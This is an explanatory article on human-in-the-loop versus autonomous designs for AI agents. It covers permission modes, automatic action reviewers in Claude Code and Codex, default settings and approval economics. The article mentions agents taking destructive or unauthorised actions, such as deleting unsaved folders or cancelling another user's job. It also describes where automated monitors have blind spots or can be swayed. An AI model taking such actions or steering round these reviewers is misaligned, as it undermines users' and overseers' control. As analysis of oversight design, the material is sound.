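# Human-in-the-loop and autonomous designs for AI agents, and the economics of each

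## What it means to keep a person in the loop

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, sending messages or issuing refunds. In a human-in-the-loop design, the agent needs a person's approval before it takes certain actions, while in an autonomous design it acts without asking. The builder's choice between the two affects both safety and economics, because it changes how many mistakes get through and how much human labour the work still needs.

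Most current agents run on large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots. In *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, contrasts the question-and-answer chatbots of a couple of years earlier with products that write and run code, manage files and work across several applications. These products can act because the model can make tool calls, which are responses that trigger a tool to run. For example, to refund a customer, the model writes a line naming the refund tool, an order number and an amount, and ordinary software reads that line and sends the money. Because this software sits between the model and the bank, it can also wait before sending the money and show a person a permission prompt, which is a request to allow or refuse that one action.

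There is no standard definition of an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two company definitions. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and tool use. Both definitions require some independence, and under OpenAI's it is doubtful whether a system that asks a person before every step is an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) requires only an AI system with tools for taking actions. This definition is more useful here because it leaves open how often the agent asks.

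### In, on and out of the loop

The term "loop" comes from control engineering, where a machine acts, senses the result and adjusts. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) traces "human in the loop" to a 1965 review for NASA by M. J. Pedelty, who divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. The debate over weapons made a three-category version familiar. In Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), an in-the-loop weapon can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. An on-the-loop weapon can do both under the supervision of an operator who can override it. Human Rights Watch (2013) later specified that this operator can intervene and terminate an engagement. An out-of-the-loop weapon needs no human input.

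The terms carry over to AI agents with little change. A human is on the loop when the agent acts without approval while a person watches and can interrupt. A human is out of the loop when the agent acts and nobody is in a position to interrupt. The first two designs are easiest to tell apart when the person is away, because an agent with a human in the loop stops at the next action that needs approval, while one with a human on the loop keeps going.

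Outside weapons, the person on the loop can often also repair the damage. A shop, for example, can sometimes recover a mistaken refund. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, has a similar ladder of autonomy, which includes letting users correct, override or compensate for automatic decisions afterwards. Scale also discourages designers from requiring approval for everything. IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, concedes in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* that continuous human oversight of all agent work becomes impractical.

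DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Defense Department to drop the loop vocabulary, partly because whether someone is in the loop depends on which steps the loop includes. In his example of adaptive cruise control, the driver is in the loop if the process includes steering and choosing to switch the system on, but on the loop if it covers only the car's speed and its distance from the car ahead. Similarly, a manager who wrote an agent's refund rules in January and has not looked since could claim to be in the loop if writing the rules counts as part of it. A fairly simple fix for agents is to attach the term to a named action, so that an agent can have a human in the loop for large refunds but not for apology emails.

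### Capability, agency and autonomy

Suppose an online shop receives 10,000 refund requests a month and gives them to an agent that can look up orders, write to customers and send money back. The owner could make any of three changes without making the other two. Installing a better model would raise the agent's capability, so it would judge more requests correctly. Capping the refund tool at $50 would lower its agency, meaning what its tools let it affect. Making it wait for a clerk's approval before every payment would lower its autonomy, meaning the extent to which its designers let it act without its user.

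In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) distinguish agency from autonomy, which earlier writers had often treated as one thing. In their example, an agent whose only tool is a calculator may run all day in the background without supervision. It has high autonomy but low agency, because it can hardly affect anything. An agent with many tools that keeps checking back with its user has more agency and less autonomy. An owner worried about damage can therefore restrict the agent's tools or require more approvals, but these measures are not interchangeable. Requiring approvals from an agent that can only look up orders, for example, would cause delay and prevent very little harm other than breaches of privacy.

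### Five roles for the user

Engineers were grading automation long before language models. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of the remote control of underwater vehicles, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out a ten-level scale of automation. At level five, which corresponds to human in the loop, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves. At level six, which corresponds to human on the loop, the computer selects an action and informs the human in time to stop it. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the history from that scale through the levels used for self-driving cars to the five levels of Feng and colleagues, who grade an agent by the role left to its user.

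In the first role, the user is an operator. A clerk at the shop works through the queue, decides what to look into, and has the agent summarise an order history or draft a reply. The agent may suggest a refund but pays it only if the clerk agrees. The clerk still handles all 10,000 requests, perhaps each a little faster.

A collaborator splits the work with the agent. The agent drafts a plan for the day's queue, and the clerk edits it so that the agent handles missing parcels and the clerk handles disputes over damaged goods. Each can see the other's progress. If the agent starts promising refunds that the shop does not owe, the clerk can take over the case and finish it.

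When the clerk is a consultant, the agent runs the queue and asks the clerk for expertise or preferences, such as whether a scratched lid counts as a defect or whether a customer of ten years should get the benefit of the doubt. The clerk can comment, pause the agent or ask it to redo a case, but may no longer be able to work on cases directly.

The agent contacts an approver only when it is stuck or reaches an action the shop has marked as consequential, such as any refund above $200. If one request in twenty is that large, the clerk answers about 500 questions a month and the agent settles most of the other 9,500 alone. The questions are also narrower. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an agent asks a consultant what they want, but with an approver it makes the choice itself and asks only for confirmation.

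When the clerk is only an observer, the agent reads, decides and pays all 10,000 requests without asking the clerk any questions. The clerk can read the activity log but can intervene only by using an emergency switch that shuts off everything the agent is doing.

These roles do not match the three loop terms exactly. The approver is in the loop for the 500 large refunds, and either on or out of the loop for the rest, depending on whether anyone is watching. An observer who follows the log as it fills is on the loop, though with a cruder way to stop the agent than that term suggests. An observer who never opens the log is effectively out of the loop.

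Feng and colleagues use the five roles to argue that autonomy is a design decision and does not simply follow from capability. They describe five versions of an agent with the same model, tools and computer, each asked to help a user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. When the user is an operator, the agent suggests search queries while the user does the research. When the user is an observer, the agent delivers a finished report with its own data analysis. A very capable agent can therefore be built to ask the user for input often, and a weak one can run alone on a simple, well-defined task.

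As an argument against inevitability this seems right to me<br>

but it settles less than it might appear to. Capability still limits which designs are worth having. Feng and colleagues propose a test that makes this visible: run the agent with no user, and if it falls short of a chosen success rate, add approvals, then consultation, and so on until it passes. The result is the least human involvement that gives acceptable work. Designers remain free to require more.

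Users also influence how much autonomy an agent has. Anthropic describes autonomy as something the model, the user and the product construct together, since a model may stop to ask a question and a user may switch approvals off. One product can also put the user in different roles. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) applied the five levels to 30 products and found some that act as an operator's assistant in ordinary chat but need almost no user involvement in a research mode. People do not always know which role they are in. Lassiter and Bent cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they had to take over from the agent.

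### Three hard cases

A clerk who must approve all 10,000 refunds might click yes on every one without reading it, which at three seconds a click would take a little over eight hours a month. The definition above would still count this as a human in the loop, because the agent cannot pay until the clerk approves. But this clerk stops fewer wrong refunds than having no clerk would, since the agent would then have to wait. DiNapoli objects to the loop concept for this reason, because it sets no threshold for the quality of human involvement. Feng and colleagues list rubber-stamping as an open problem for the approver role.

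"Human in the loop" is more practical as a description of a product's design, with oversight measured separately. If the definition required attentive approval, nobody could classify a product without studying the people who use it. The measure of oversight is the catch rate, the share of harmful or wrong actions that a reviewer stops, and this clerk's is zero.

In the second case the shop replaces the clerk with an automatic reviewer, a separate AI model that allows or blocks each refund. The reviewer may well have a higher catch rate than the clerk who reads nothing, but no human is in the loop for those payments. In Feng and colleagues' five roles, an AI system can also be the user if it issued the original request. If a coordinating agent sends requests to the refund agent and signs off its payments, the coordinating agent is the user, in the role of approver. A reviewer that only vets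 payments is not a user, because it requested nothing. A refund agent can therefore be at the approver level with no person involved, so its autonomy level alone does not show whether a human oversees it.

The third case is a refund agent that a vendor sells as fully autonomous while workers at another site read the requests and press the buttons. The shop's owner believes their own role is that of an observer, but the workers decide every case. If the software contributes nothing, the product is not an AI agent in any useful sense. DiNapoli quotes the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price, who add people "hidden from view" to the usual list of humans in, on and off the loop. The five roles miss these workers because they describe the user, which here is the shop. A proper description of the product has to say which person is in the loop and who employs them. The vendor's price also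 has to cover wages that the buyer does not know about.

An agent can look autonomous to outsiders even when the customer using it has kept a human check. Anthropic warns that its own measurements have this problem, because a person may review an agent's output at a later stage that doesn't appear in the company's traffic.

### Augmentation and automation

Augmentation means using AI to help a person do a task better or take on new tasks. Automation means using AI to do a task that a person did before. Both terms describe what happens to a person's work, whereas "human-in-the-loop" and "autonomous" describe who can stop an action, so the two pairs of terms don't necessarily match.

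Suppose the shop receives 10,000 requests a month and a clerk without AI settles 50 in an eight-hour day. Over 20 working days, each clerk settles 1,000, so the shop employs ten. It then brings in an agent that investigates each request and proposes a decision, which a clerk must read and approve. At two minutes each, the approvals take about 333 hours a month, or roughly the working hours of two clerks. Every refund still has a human in the loop, but the shop needs about two clerks instead of ten. Unless the volume of requests grows or the other eight find new work there, the supervised agent has replaced most of the team.

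Researchers on undersea vehicles in the 1970s described four roles for a computer that fit this case fairly well. It could extend a human operator's abilities, relieve the operator of some work, stand by as a backup, or replace the operator. Relief for each worker can amount to replacement across a group. An agent that takes over four fifths of a clerk's effort relieves that clerk, but the same saving across ten clerks equals eight salaries.

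The opposite mismatch also occurs. The shop could have an agent read all the month's requests overnight, group them by product and report that one model of kettle keeps failing. Nobody approves its steps or watches it work. But no clerk had time to do this analysis before, and in the morning a clerk can ring the supplier about the kettles.

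## How agent products divide decisions between person and agent

Most agent products give users several ways to affect what the agent does. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) counts pauses for permission, clarification or other input as human-in-the-loop checkpoints. Products also involve users without pausing, for example through rules the user writes in advance. Coding agents offer nearly all of these options, and users can often switch between them mid-task.

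### Approving actions and plans

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads and edits a developer's files and runs shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). According to Anthropic, its Manual mode stops before most actions that edit a file, run a shell command or reach the network. The agent chooses which action to propose, and the person decides whether that exact action goes ahead. Each prompt leaves the agent idle until someone answers. Anthropic estimates in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. Answering that many prompts can cause approval fatigue, a loss of attention, and most of the other elements are ways for the agent to ask less often.

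Plan approval moves the person's decision to the start of the task, replacing many short interruptions with one long one. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads the code, runs commands to explore it and writes a plan, but normally cannot edit the project until the user approves. The user can rewrite the plan, send it back with comments or accept it. A user who accepts the plan also chooses whether to check each edit or leave that to an automatic reviewer. The agent still decides any details the plan leaves out. For example, a plan to "remove obsolete test data" may not say which folders to delete.

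Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. Part of this gap probably arises because users also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as wanting a different feature or a simpler design. Still, the gap suggests that many users read the plans.

### Deciding in advance

A standing allow-rule lets the user approve a whole class of actions once, such as running the project's tests. The agent then chooses when to run them without asking again. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a user can approve an action once or grant a more limited version of this rule, which approves that type of action for the rest of the session (OpenAI, 2026).

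The broader an approval rule is, the more decisions the user hands to the agent. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, part of the Codex documentation, recommends a narrow rule for the test command over a broad one for every command that begins with "python". Python runs whatever program the agent has written, so the broad rule approves actions that nobody has considered.

Rules can also add interruptions. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* shows how to write an ask-rule that makes the agent request approval before every push, the step that uploads code changes to a shared repository. A deny-rule blocks a matching action outright.

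A sandbox is a technical boundary that limits which files, networks and systems an agent can reach. A person or company sets the boundary, the operating system enforces it, and the agent decides everything inside it. In Feng and colleagues' terms, a sandbox lowers the agent's agency so that its owner can tolerate more autonomy. The sandbox causes no interruptions until the agent needs something outside it, and then the product has to refuse, ask the user or ask another model. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the engineer John Hughes calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

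A separate AI model, rather than the person, decides whether to allow each action the agent proposes. It applies a policy that the vendor supplies and the customer can usually adjust. The person hears about an action only if this model blocks it or the agent gets stuck. This takes much less of the person's attention, but it adds computing and delay because the second model has to run before each action.

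### Questions, interruptions and finished work

An agent can also ask a question that no rule requires, such as which of two databases the user meant. The person chooses the answer, but the agent decides whether to ask, so the number of these questions depends heavily on how the developer has trained and instructed the model. In Claude Code's auto mode, instructions encourage the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions, though it still asks when the user's request explicitly depends on an answer. A stricter mode for unattended scripts removes the agent's question tool. A permission prompt is a more dependable way to involve the person, because ordinary software enforces the pause even when the model would not have asked.

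A user who is on the loop can interrupt the agent at any moment. This design has no scheduled stops, but it takes up the user's attention for as long as they watch. It also works badly for fast actions such as deleting a folder, which can take less than a second.

Claude Code users can make an interruption last by stating a limit in conversation. If a user tells the agent to wait for their review before deploying, the automatic reviewer blocks deployments until the user lifts the limit, even if the agent concludes that the condition has been met<br>

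. Anthropic still recommends a deny-rule for a firm guarantee, since a long session may drop the message that stated the limit.

In some designs, a person reviews the agent's work once it is finished. Software teams already work this way with pull requests, which are proposed code changes that need approval before they join the main version. At Nuro, one of Anthropic's customers, research agents run overnight and engineers find finished pull requests in the morning. The agent makes every decision along the way, and the engineers decide whether to accept the result. Reviewing once per task keeps interruptions low. However, a pull request shows only changes to files in the repository, so if the agent also shut down a cloud server, the reviewer has to learn that from somewhere else.

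Logs can fill some of this gap. OpenAI records its staff's requests to Codex, the approval decisions and the results of each tool call. When a security alert concerns Codex, an AI system reads these records and passes its analysis to the security team.

Some organisations are also automating the review of finished work. PyTorch, an open-source machine-learning project, now lets an AI reviewer approve pull requests from the project's maintainers, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026). The system is modelled on one at Meta, which automatically accepts low-risk changes after safety checks, a risk score and a language model's review. Codex can also review pull requests automatically, according to OpenAI's *Review GitHub pull requests with Codex*. Claude Code's defaults are more conservative, since its automatic reviewer blocks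 the agent from merging a pull request that no human has approved.

### Auto mode in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six modes, ranging from one in which the agent asks before doing anything except reads to one in which it asks about almost nothing. Auto mode is near the permissive end and is now the usual starting mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it in March as a safer alternative to turning off all permission prompts.

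When the agent proposes an action in auto mode, Claude Code first looks for a matching rule. As in other modes, deny-rules block the action and ask-rules prompt the user. Narrow allow-rules still apply, but Claude Code ignores allow-rules that would let the agent run arbitrary programs. It then allows read-only actions and edits to files in the project folder, except sensitive files such as its own settings. Hughes trusts these edits because developers can review them through version control, the software that records a project's history. Nearly everything else, including most shell commands and network requests, goes to the automatic reviewer, which Anthropic calls the classifier.

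The classifier works in two stages. A fast first stage gives a yes-or-no answer, with instructions to err towards blocking. If it flags the action, the second stage reasons step by step about the same material before deciding. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 10,000 actions from its employees' real sessions. The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two together blocked 0.4%. But the second stage also releases a few dangerous actions that the first would have stopped.

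Anthropic lets the classifier read the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages the agent has read. Hughes says Anthropic does this so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision and hostile text on a web page cannot reach the classifier directly. The restriction also hides useful evidence. For example, if the agent cancels a job by its number, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

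Much of the classifier's work is deciding what the user has authorised. Some rules, including the built-in one against sending private data outside, apply whatever the user says. Others allow an action if the user has specifically described it. For example, a request to "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, which overwrites the shared history, but a request to force-push a named branch does. In a case adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. Auto mode would block this because the job might belong to someone else.

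The session normally continues after a block. The agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route, while the user gets a notification and can let the agent retry the action. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the next prompted action. If nobody is there to ask in an unattended run, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent carries on with the rest. In Hughes's account, such a run ends at that point, so Anthropic has since changed the design. It has also changed the rules, which at first blocked pushes straight to a project's main branch and now allow them.

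### The sandbox and Auto-review in Codex

Codex has separate settings for what the agent can access and when it must ask for approval. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes three common sandbox modes, in which the agent can only read, can also edit within the project, or has no restrictions. Depending on the approval policy, Codex either asks before running any command outside a trusted set, asks only when the agent needs to leave the sandbox, or never asks. The usual combination for local work lets the agent edit files and run commands in the project folder, with network access off, and requires approval for anything beyond that.

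With auto-review, when the agent needs to act outside the sandbox, Codex sends the request to a second agent instead of the user. The sandbox's limits stay the same, and anything the agent could already do inside it still runs without review.

This reviewer receives more information than Claude Code's classifier does. It receives the user's messages, the main agent's visible updates, and relevant actions and their results, and it can look up missing facts. It does not receive the main agent's hidden reasoning. The extra information should help it judge unfamiliar requests, but also exposes it to the agent's own account of events, which Anthropic chose to withhold from its classifier.

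The reviewer then rates the action's risk. Under the policy in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, low-risk and medium-risk actions can proceed if no rule forbids them, high-risk actions also need enough authorisation from the user, and the reviewer denies critical-risk actions. If the review fails or runs out of time, the action does not run.

After a denial, the main agent must find a materially safer way to proceed or stop and ask the user. Codex ends the agent's current turn after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can approve one retry of a denied action, but the reviewer checks the retry too, and the policy may still forbid it.

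Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. They illustrate this with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which the sandbox let 9,280 run without review. Manual approval would have interrupted users for the other 720. Auto-review approved 713 of these and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask. The agent therefore interrupted users 240 times less often than under manual approval.

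These figures measure convenience and don't show whether the 713 approvals were correct. Trębacz and colleagues note that the ratios depend on the task and how the user set up the sandbox. The sandbox had also removed about 93% of possible prompts before any reviewer was involved. OpenAI uses the same pairing for agents that run persistently, according to its account of securing them.

### Following one deletion through each design

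Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix failing tests and tidy old test data. The project has a folder of sample orders that the developer made yesterday and has not yet saved to version control. The agent wrongly concludes that nothing uses the folder and issues a command to delete it.

In Claude Code's Manual mode, the developer sees the command, including the name of the folder, before it runs. Even if it is the fifteenth prompt of the afternoon, after a series of edits and test runs, the developer can still refuse it.

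In auto mode, a rule allows the edits, and the classifier reviews the deletion. Before running a destructive command like this one, Claude Code checks for work not saved in version control and passes the result to the classifier. The default rules prohibit irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session, and "tidy up" is too vague to count as permission. If the classifier applies these rules correctly, it blocks the deletion and the developer gets a notice. If it wrongly allows the deletion, the developer sees nothing at the time. The pull request won't show the loss either, because the files were never in version control. To discover it, the developer would have to read the session log or look for the folder.

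With full access, which Claude Code calls bypassing permissions, the command runs at once and the developer is equally unlikely to notice until later. Even in this mode, Claude Code by default still asks about or refuses the most sweeping deletions, such as deleting the user's home directory. In a terminal, the prompt in auto and bypass modes expires after two minutes, and Claude Code then refuses the deletion.

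In Codex, by contrast, the same mistaken deletion needs no approval under the usual settings, because the folder is inside the project, where the sandbox lets the agent change files. Turning on Auto-review makes no difference, because the agent never asks to cross the sandbox boundary. To see such commands before they run, a developer has to choose the stricter policy, which requires approval for commands that can change anything. Codex makes the project's saved history read-only within the sandbox, but this folder was never part of that history.

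If the folder were on a shared drive outside the project, deleting it would cross the boundary. Codex would prompt the developer under manual approval, and the second agent would decide under Auto-review. With full access, Codex has neither a sandbox nor approvals, so it would delete the folder without asking.

| Setting | Claude Code | Codex, folder inside the project | Codex, folder outside the project |
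|---|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | Prompt before the deletion | Only afterwards | Prompt before the deletion |
| Automatic review | Notice if the reviewer blocks it, otherwise only afterwards | Only afterwards | Notice if the reviewer denies it, otherwise only afterwards |
| Full access | Only afterwards | Only afterwards | Only afterwards |

"Manual approval" therefore means more oversight in Claude Code, where it covers most changes, than in Codex's usual setup, where it covers actions that reach outside the sandbox.

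### Confirming a purchase

A shopping agent can search, compare prices and fill a basket without committing its user to anything, so payment is the natural place for a checkpoint. In a confirm-before-purchase design, the agent stops before paying and shows the item, seller, total price and delivery address, and the person decides whether to buy. The agent has already chosen which products to compare, and the person may never see the ones it left out. This design interrupts the person once per order. The approval should cover only the order on the screen, so that a change of price or seller triggers a new request.

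Claude Code and Codex both let the maker of an outside tool trigger an approval step. In Claude Code, the maker can mark a tool as requiring the user's involvement, which sends the prompt straight to the user and prevents an allow-rule or the classifier from approving the action instead. A payment tool with this mark would need the user's approval for every purchase, even in auto mode. Codex always requires approval for a tool that its maker has labelled destructive, but with Auto-review on, a second agent can give that approval.

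Codex also requires approval for a browser's first visit to a website, and Auto-review can grant it. When the agent operates desktop applications, requests for access to an application still go to the user. Approving a website or an application is a much looser check than approving a purchase, because an agent allowed onto a shopping site can then choose between a $20 kettle and a $200 one.

### Handing a customer to staff

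Customer-service agents often use a handoff, in which the agent transfers a case to a person. The refund agent from the earlier example might answer delivery questions and pay small refunds on its own, but pass a disputed $400 order to a clerk. The clerk would then take over the conversation, decide whether to give the refund and deal with whatever follows. In an approval design, the clerk would only confirm or refuse the agent's proposed refund, and the agent would finish the conversation.

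This makes a handoff more expensive than an approval. If 500 of the shop's 10,000 monthly requests need a person, approving them at two minutes each takes about 17 hours. A clerk who settles 50 cases in an eight-hour day would need 80 hours to settle the same 500. A good summary from the agent could shorten that, since the clerk would not have to ask for the order number again, but the cases that reach staff are likely to be harder than average. The customer may also have to wait for a clerk to become free.

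Designers can choose what triggers a handoff from the agent to a person. A fixed rule can send every refund above $200 to staff, and ordinary software can enforce it. The customer can ask for a person, which catches cases where the agent is confidently wrong, if the customer notices. Or the agent can hand off cases it judges it can't handle. This uses the least staff time on routine cases, but the agent has no reason to call staff when it doesn't recognise its own mistake, such as misreading the returns policy and refusing a valid refund.

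## How default settings change the amount of oversight

The mode a Claude Code session starts in matters, even though a developer can switch from automatic review back to manual approval with one keypress. Many people never change default settings, including ones with much larger consequences.

### Why people keep a default

Changing a setting takes effort, because people at least have to find out that it exists and what the alternatives do. People may also treat the default as advice, because they reasonably assume the company knows its own product. Others intend to change it but never do, which economists call inertia.

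The classic evidence comes from 401(k) plans, the retirement accounts that many American employers offer. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large US company that stopped requiring employees to sign up for its plan and instead enrolled them automatically unless they opted out. The plan's economic terms did not change. Fifteen months later, participation was 48 percentage points higher among new hires and 11 points higher overall, according to a summary by Choi, Laibson and colleagues.

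Many of the new hires also kept the company's default contribution rate and investment fund, although few earlier employees had chosen that combination. Madrian and Shea attribute this to inertia and to employees taking the default as investment advice. The default was often a poor choice, since many of these employees missed part of the employer's matching contribution, as Chicago Booth's *Savings in America* notes.

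Defaults do not always work this well. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 studies and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, which is large for behavioural research. But several studies found no significant effect, and in two, people moved away from the default. The effect was stronger where people saw the default as a recommendation or as the status quo.

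An employee in a pension plan rarely has to think about it again, whereas a developer who stays in Manual mode has to respond to every permission prompt. Inertia should therefore be more likely to keep people in an automatic mode than in a manual one.

### How users left manual approval

Manual mode was Claude Code's default until August 2026, but many users had switched out of it by then. In Anthropic's study from early 2026, new users auto-approved every action in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced here means roughly 750 sessions, according to The Decoder's news report on the study, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

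The study covered people who signed up since September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. Anthropic interprets the rise as a gradual build-up of trust, and partly as users adjusting the product to their preferences. Selection may also explain some of the rise, since people who use an agent that heavily may have wanted more autonomy from the start.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it next stops. Anthropic's explanation is that newcomers have little reason to interrupt because they check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. If so, experienced users have moved from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop oversight.

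The figures are consistent with that explanation but don't prove it. Anthropic reports the two rates separately, so some of the extra interruptions may come from sessions that still had prompts. Users may also interrupt because they have changed their minds. Users can realistically watch only short turns. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by January one in a thousand ran for more than 45 minutes.

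Companies that build their own agents on Anthropic's models also had less human involvement in harder tasks. Anthropic estimates that a person was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. One likely reason is that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about a percentage point a week. It also reported that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had nearly equivalent rules for programs such as Python. The announcement does not specify whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. Nearly everyone who wrote a rule removed most of the protection if the percentages are of all active users, while about a quarter of active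 users did so if they are of rule-writers.

Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command at least once. A better sign of habit is that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

Users who still saw prompts approved 93% of them in Anthropic's March figures and 97% in its August figures. A high approval rate alone does not show carelessness, because a careful reviewer would also approve a long run of harmless commands. The increase is slightly stronger evidence of carelessness. As users write rules for routine commands, the remaining prompts should be more questionable, and attentive users would refuse a larger share of them. However, the increase could also come from better models proposing fewer bad actions.

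### The change of default in 2026

On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions would start in auto mode from August 14 on its Pro and Max plans for individuals and its Team plan for smaller organisations. Anthropic also stopped charging these customers for the computing that the automatic reviewer uses, so keeping the new default would not cost them more.

Enterprise customers kept Manual mode at first, as did developers who pay by use or reach the models through cloud providers such as Amazon Bedrock. Anthropic wanted to give their administrators time to review the change and planned to switch them within a month, but it took about seven weeks. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code changelog*, sessions through outside cloud providers switched on September 25, and auto mode became the starting mode "on every plan and provider" on September 28.

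The enterprise change is therefore complete for people who use Claude Code in a terminal or in VS Code, a popular code editor, except in organisations that have configured another mode or have not updated to version 2.1.283 or later. The change arrived with that version (Aleinikov, 2026, *Claude Code Modes Compared*).

Anthropic scheduled the change later for the Claude apps. On October 22 it announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most of them the following week, again on Pro, Max and Team plans. It promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing their organisations' default, but gave no date.

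The developer Ganglani (2026), in *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules*, calls this a quiet change that may have loosened a team's safety without anyone's approval. Anthropic announced the August change in a long article, so "quiet" better describes the September change, which has one line in the changelog among dozens about matters such as timestamps and menu labels. Claude Code shows a notice the first time the new default applies, but the developer who sees it may not be responsible for the company's security. Anthropic had said it would notify Enterprise administrators beforehand.

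According to OpenAI's documentation as of May 2026, Codex still sends approval requests to a person by default, and Auto-review is optional. It isn't obvious which default provides more oversight, because Codex asks a person only when an action would go outside its sandbox, while Claude Code's automatic reviewer also checks most shell commands inside the project folder. A developer worried about an agent uploading private code might prefer Codex's default, but one with a lot of unsaved work might prefer Claude Code's.

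Anthropic has also made automatic review the default for some agents that other companies build. Since November 4, its setup assistant for Claude Managed Agents, a service for building and running such agents, has applied a policy labelled "Judge risky actions" to each new agent's built-in tools. Builders can opt out by telling the assistant to let the agent run without asking, which removes this check.

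### Who sets the default, and what they want

Claude Code's built-in default applies only where nobody has set another. According to Anthropic's documentation, a user can choose a starting mode for one session or for every session on their machine. A project can also include its own setting, but this cannot turn on auto or bypass mode in a terminal, so a downloaded project cannot remove the prompts for whoever opens it. An administrator can set a default for the whole organisation, which overrides the one in a user's own settings file. Employees can still switch to auto mode during a session unless the administrator disables it.

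Anthropic benefits when customers use its agent more, and it presents longer uninterrupted work as an advantage of auto mode. It reports that auto mode users on Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests, although the people who opted in may already have been more productive. However, Anthropic's reputation would suffer if its default let an agent wipe a customer's database.

The interface favours auto mode too. In Manual mode, the prompt for a shell command can include an option to approve the command and switch to auto mode. Users can also request a report on their own sessions, which since September has included an estimate of how many prompts auto mode could have handled. After the first-session notice, users in auto mode have to remember on their own that Manual mode is available.

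Administrators are responsible for leaks and outages but don't have to respond to the prompts themselves, so they may require more approvals than their developers will tolerate. Too many approvals can lead developers to avoid oversight altogether. Anthropic says that Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 employees, which also meant it didn't have to maintain lists of allowed commands by hand.

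An employee who clicks "don't ask again" saves their own time, but the employer bears most of the loss if the agent later leaks the company's code. A hobbyist working on a personal computer both saves the time and bears the risk, so they have more reason to weigh the two. Neither is likely to know how often agents make serious mistakes, which is one reason both might accept the vendor's default setting.

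### Whether the new default removed a working check

Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that manual approval had largely stopped working as a check. The approval rates and allow-rules support this, and in the company's study of 1,053 paid testers, the automatic reviewer stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. Auto mode is probably an improvement for a user who approves everything or has a rule allowing any Python program.

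However, the new default did not automatically apply to the users with the least oversight. A session starts in bypass mode only if someone requested it through a setting or a startup option, either of which overrides the built-in default. So the users behind that 25% of sessions received, at most, a one-time offer to switch.

Anthropic automatically moved users to auto mode if they had never set a mode. Many of them were presumably clicking through prompts, but others read the prompts and were content with Manual mode. These careful users had no reason to record that preference in a settings file, because Manual was already the default. Although Vonk (2026) had chosen auto mode in June, *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* makes a similar point, that a default also applies to everyone who never thought about it.

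These careful users lose a safety check and also a chance to catch ordinary mistakes early. At a 3% rejection rate, a developer who answers 100 prompts a day refuses three of them. Some of those refusals are probably for reasons other than danger, such as the agent being about to edit the wrong file or rerun a slow test. Anthropic designed the automatic reviewer to stop destructive or unauthorised actions, so it will usually allow an action that is only mistaken. The developer can still correct the mistake later, but by then the agent may have done more work that depends on it.

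Default settings may affect new users most. In early 2026, new users kept at least some manual approval in about 80% of their sessions, so they could see what the agent did before they trusted it. Someone who installs Claude Code now can skip that stage without knowing about it.

Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions during high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers rely on. Under the old default, developers got the prompts whether or not they recognised that a task was high-stakes. Now they have to recognise it in advance and switch modes, or have an ask-rule in place. Aleinikov recommends combining auto mode with ask-rules, deny-rules and a sandbox, so that a person still reviews selected actions. This setup is sensible, but people who stick with defaults tend not to make the effort it requires.

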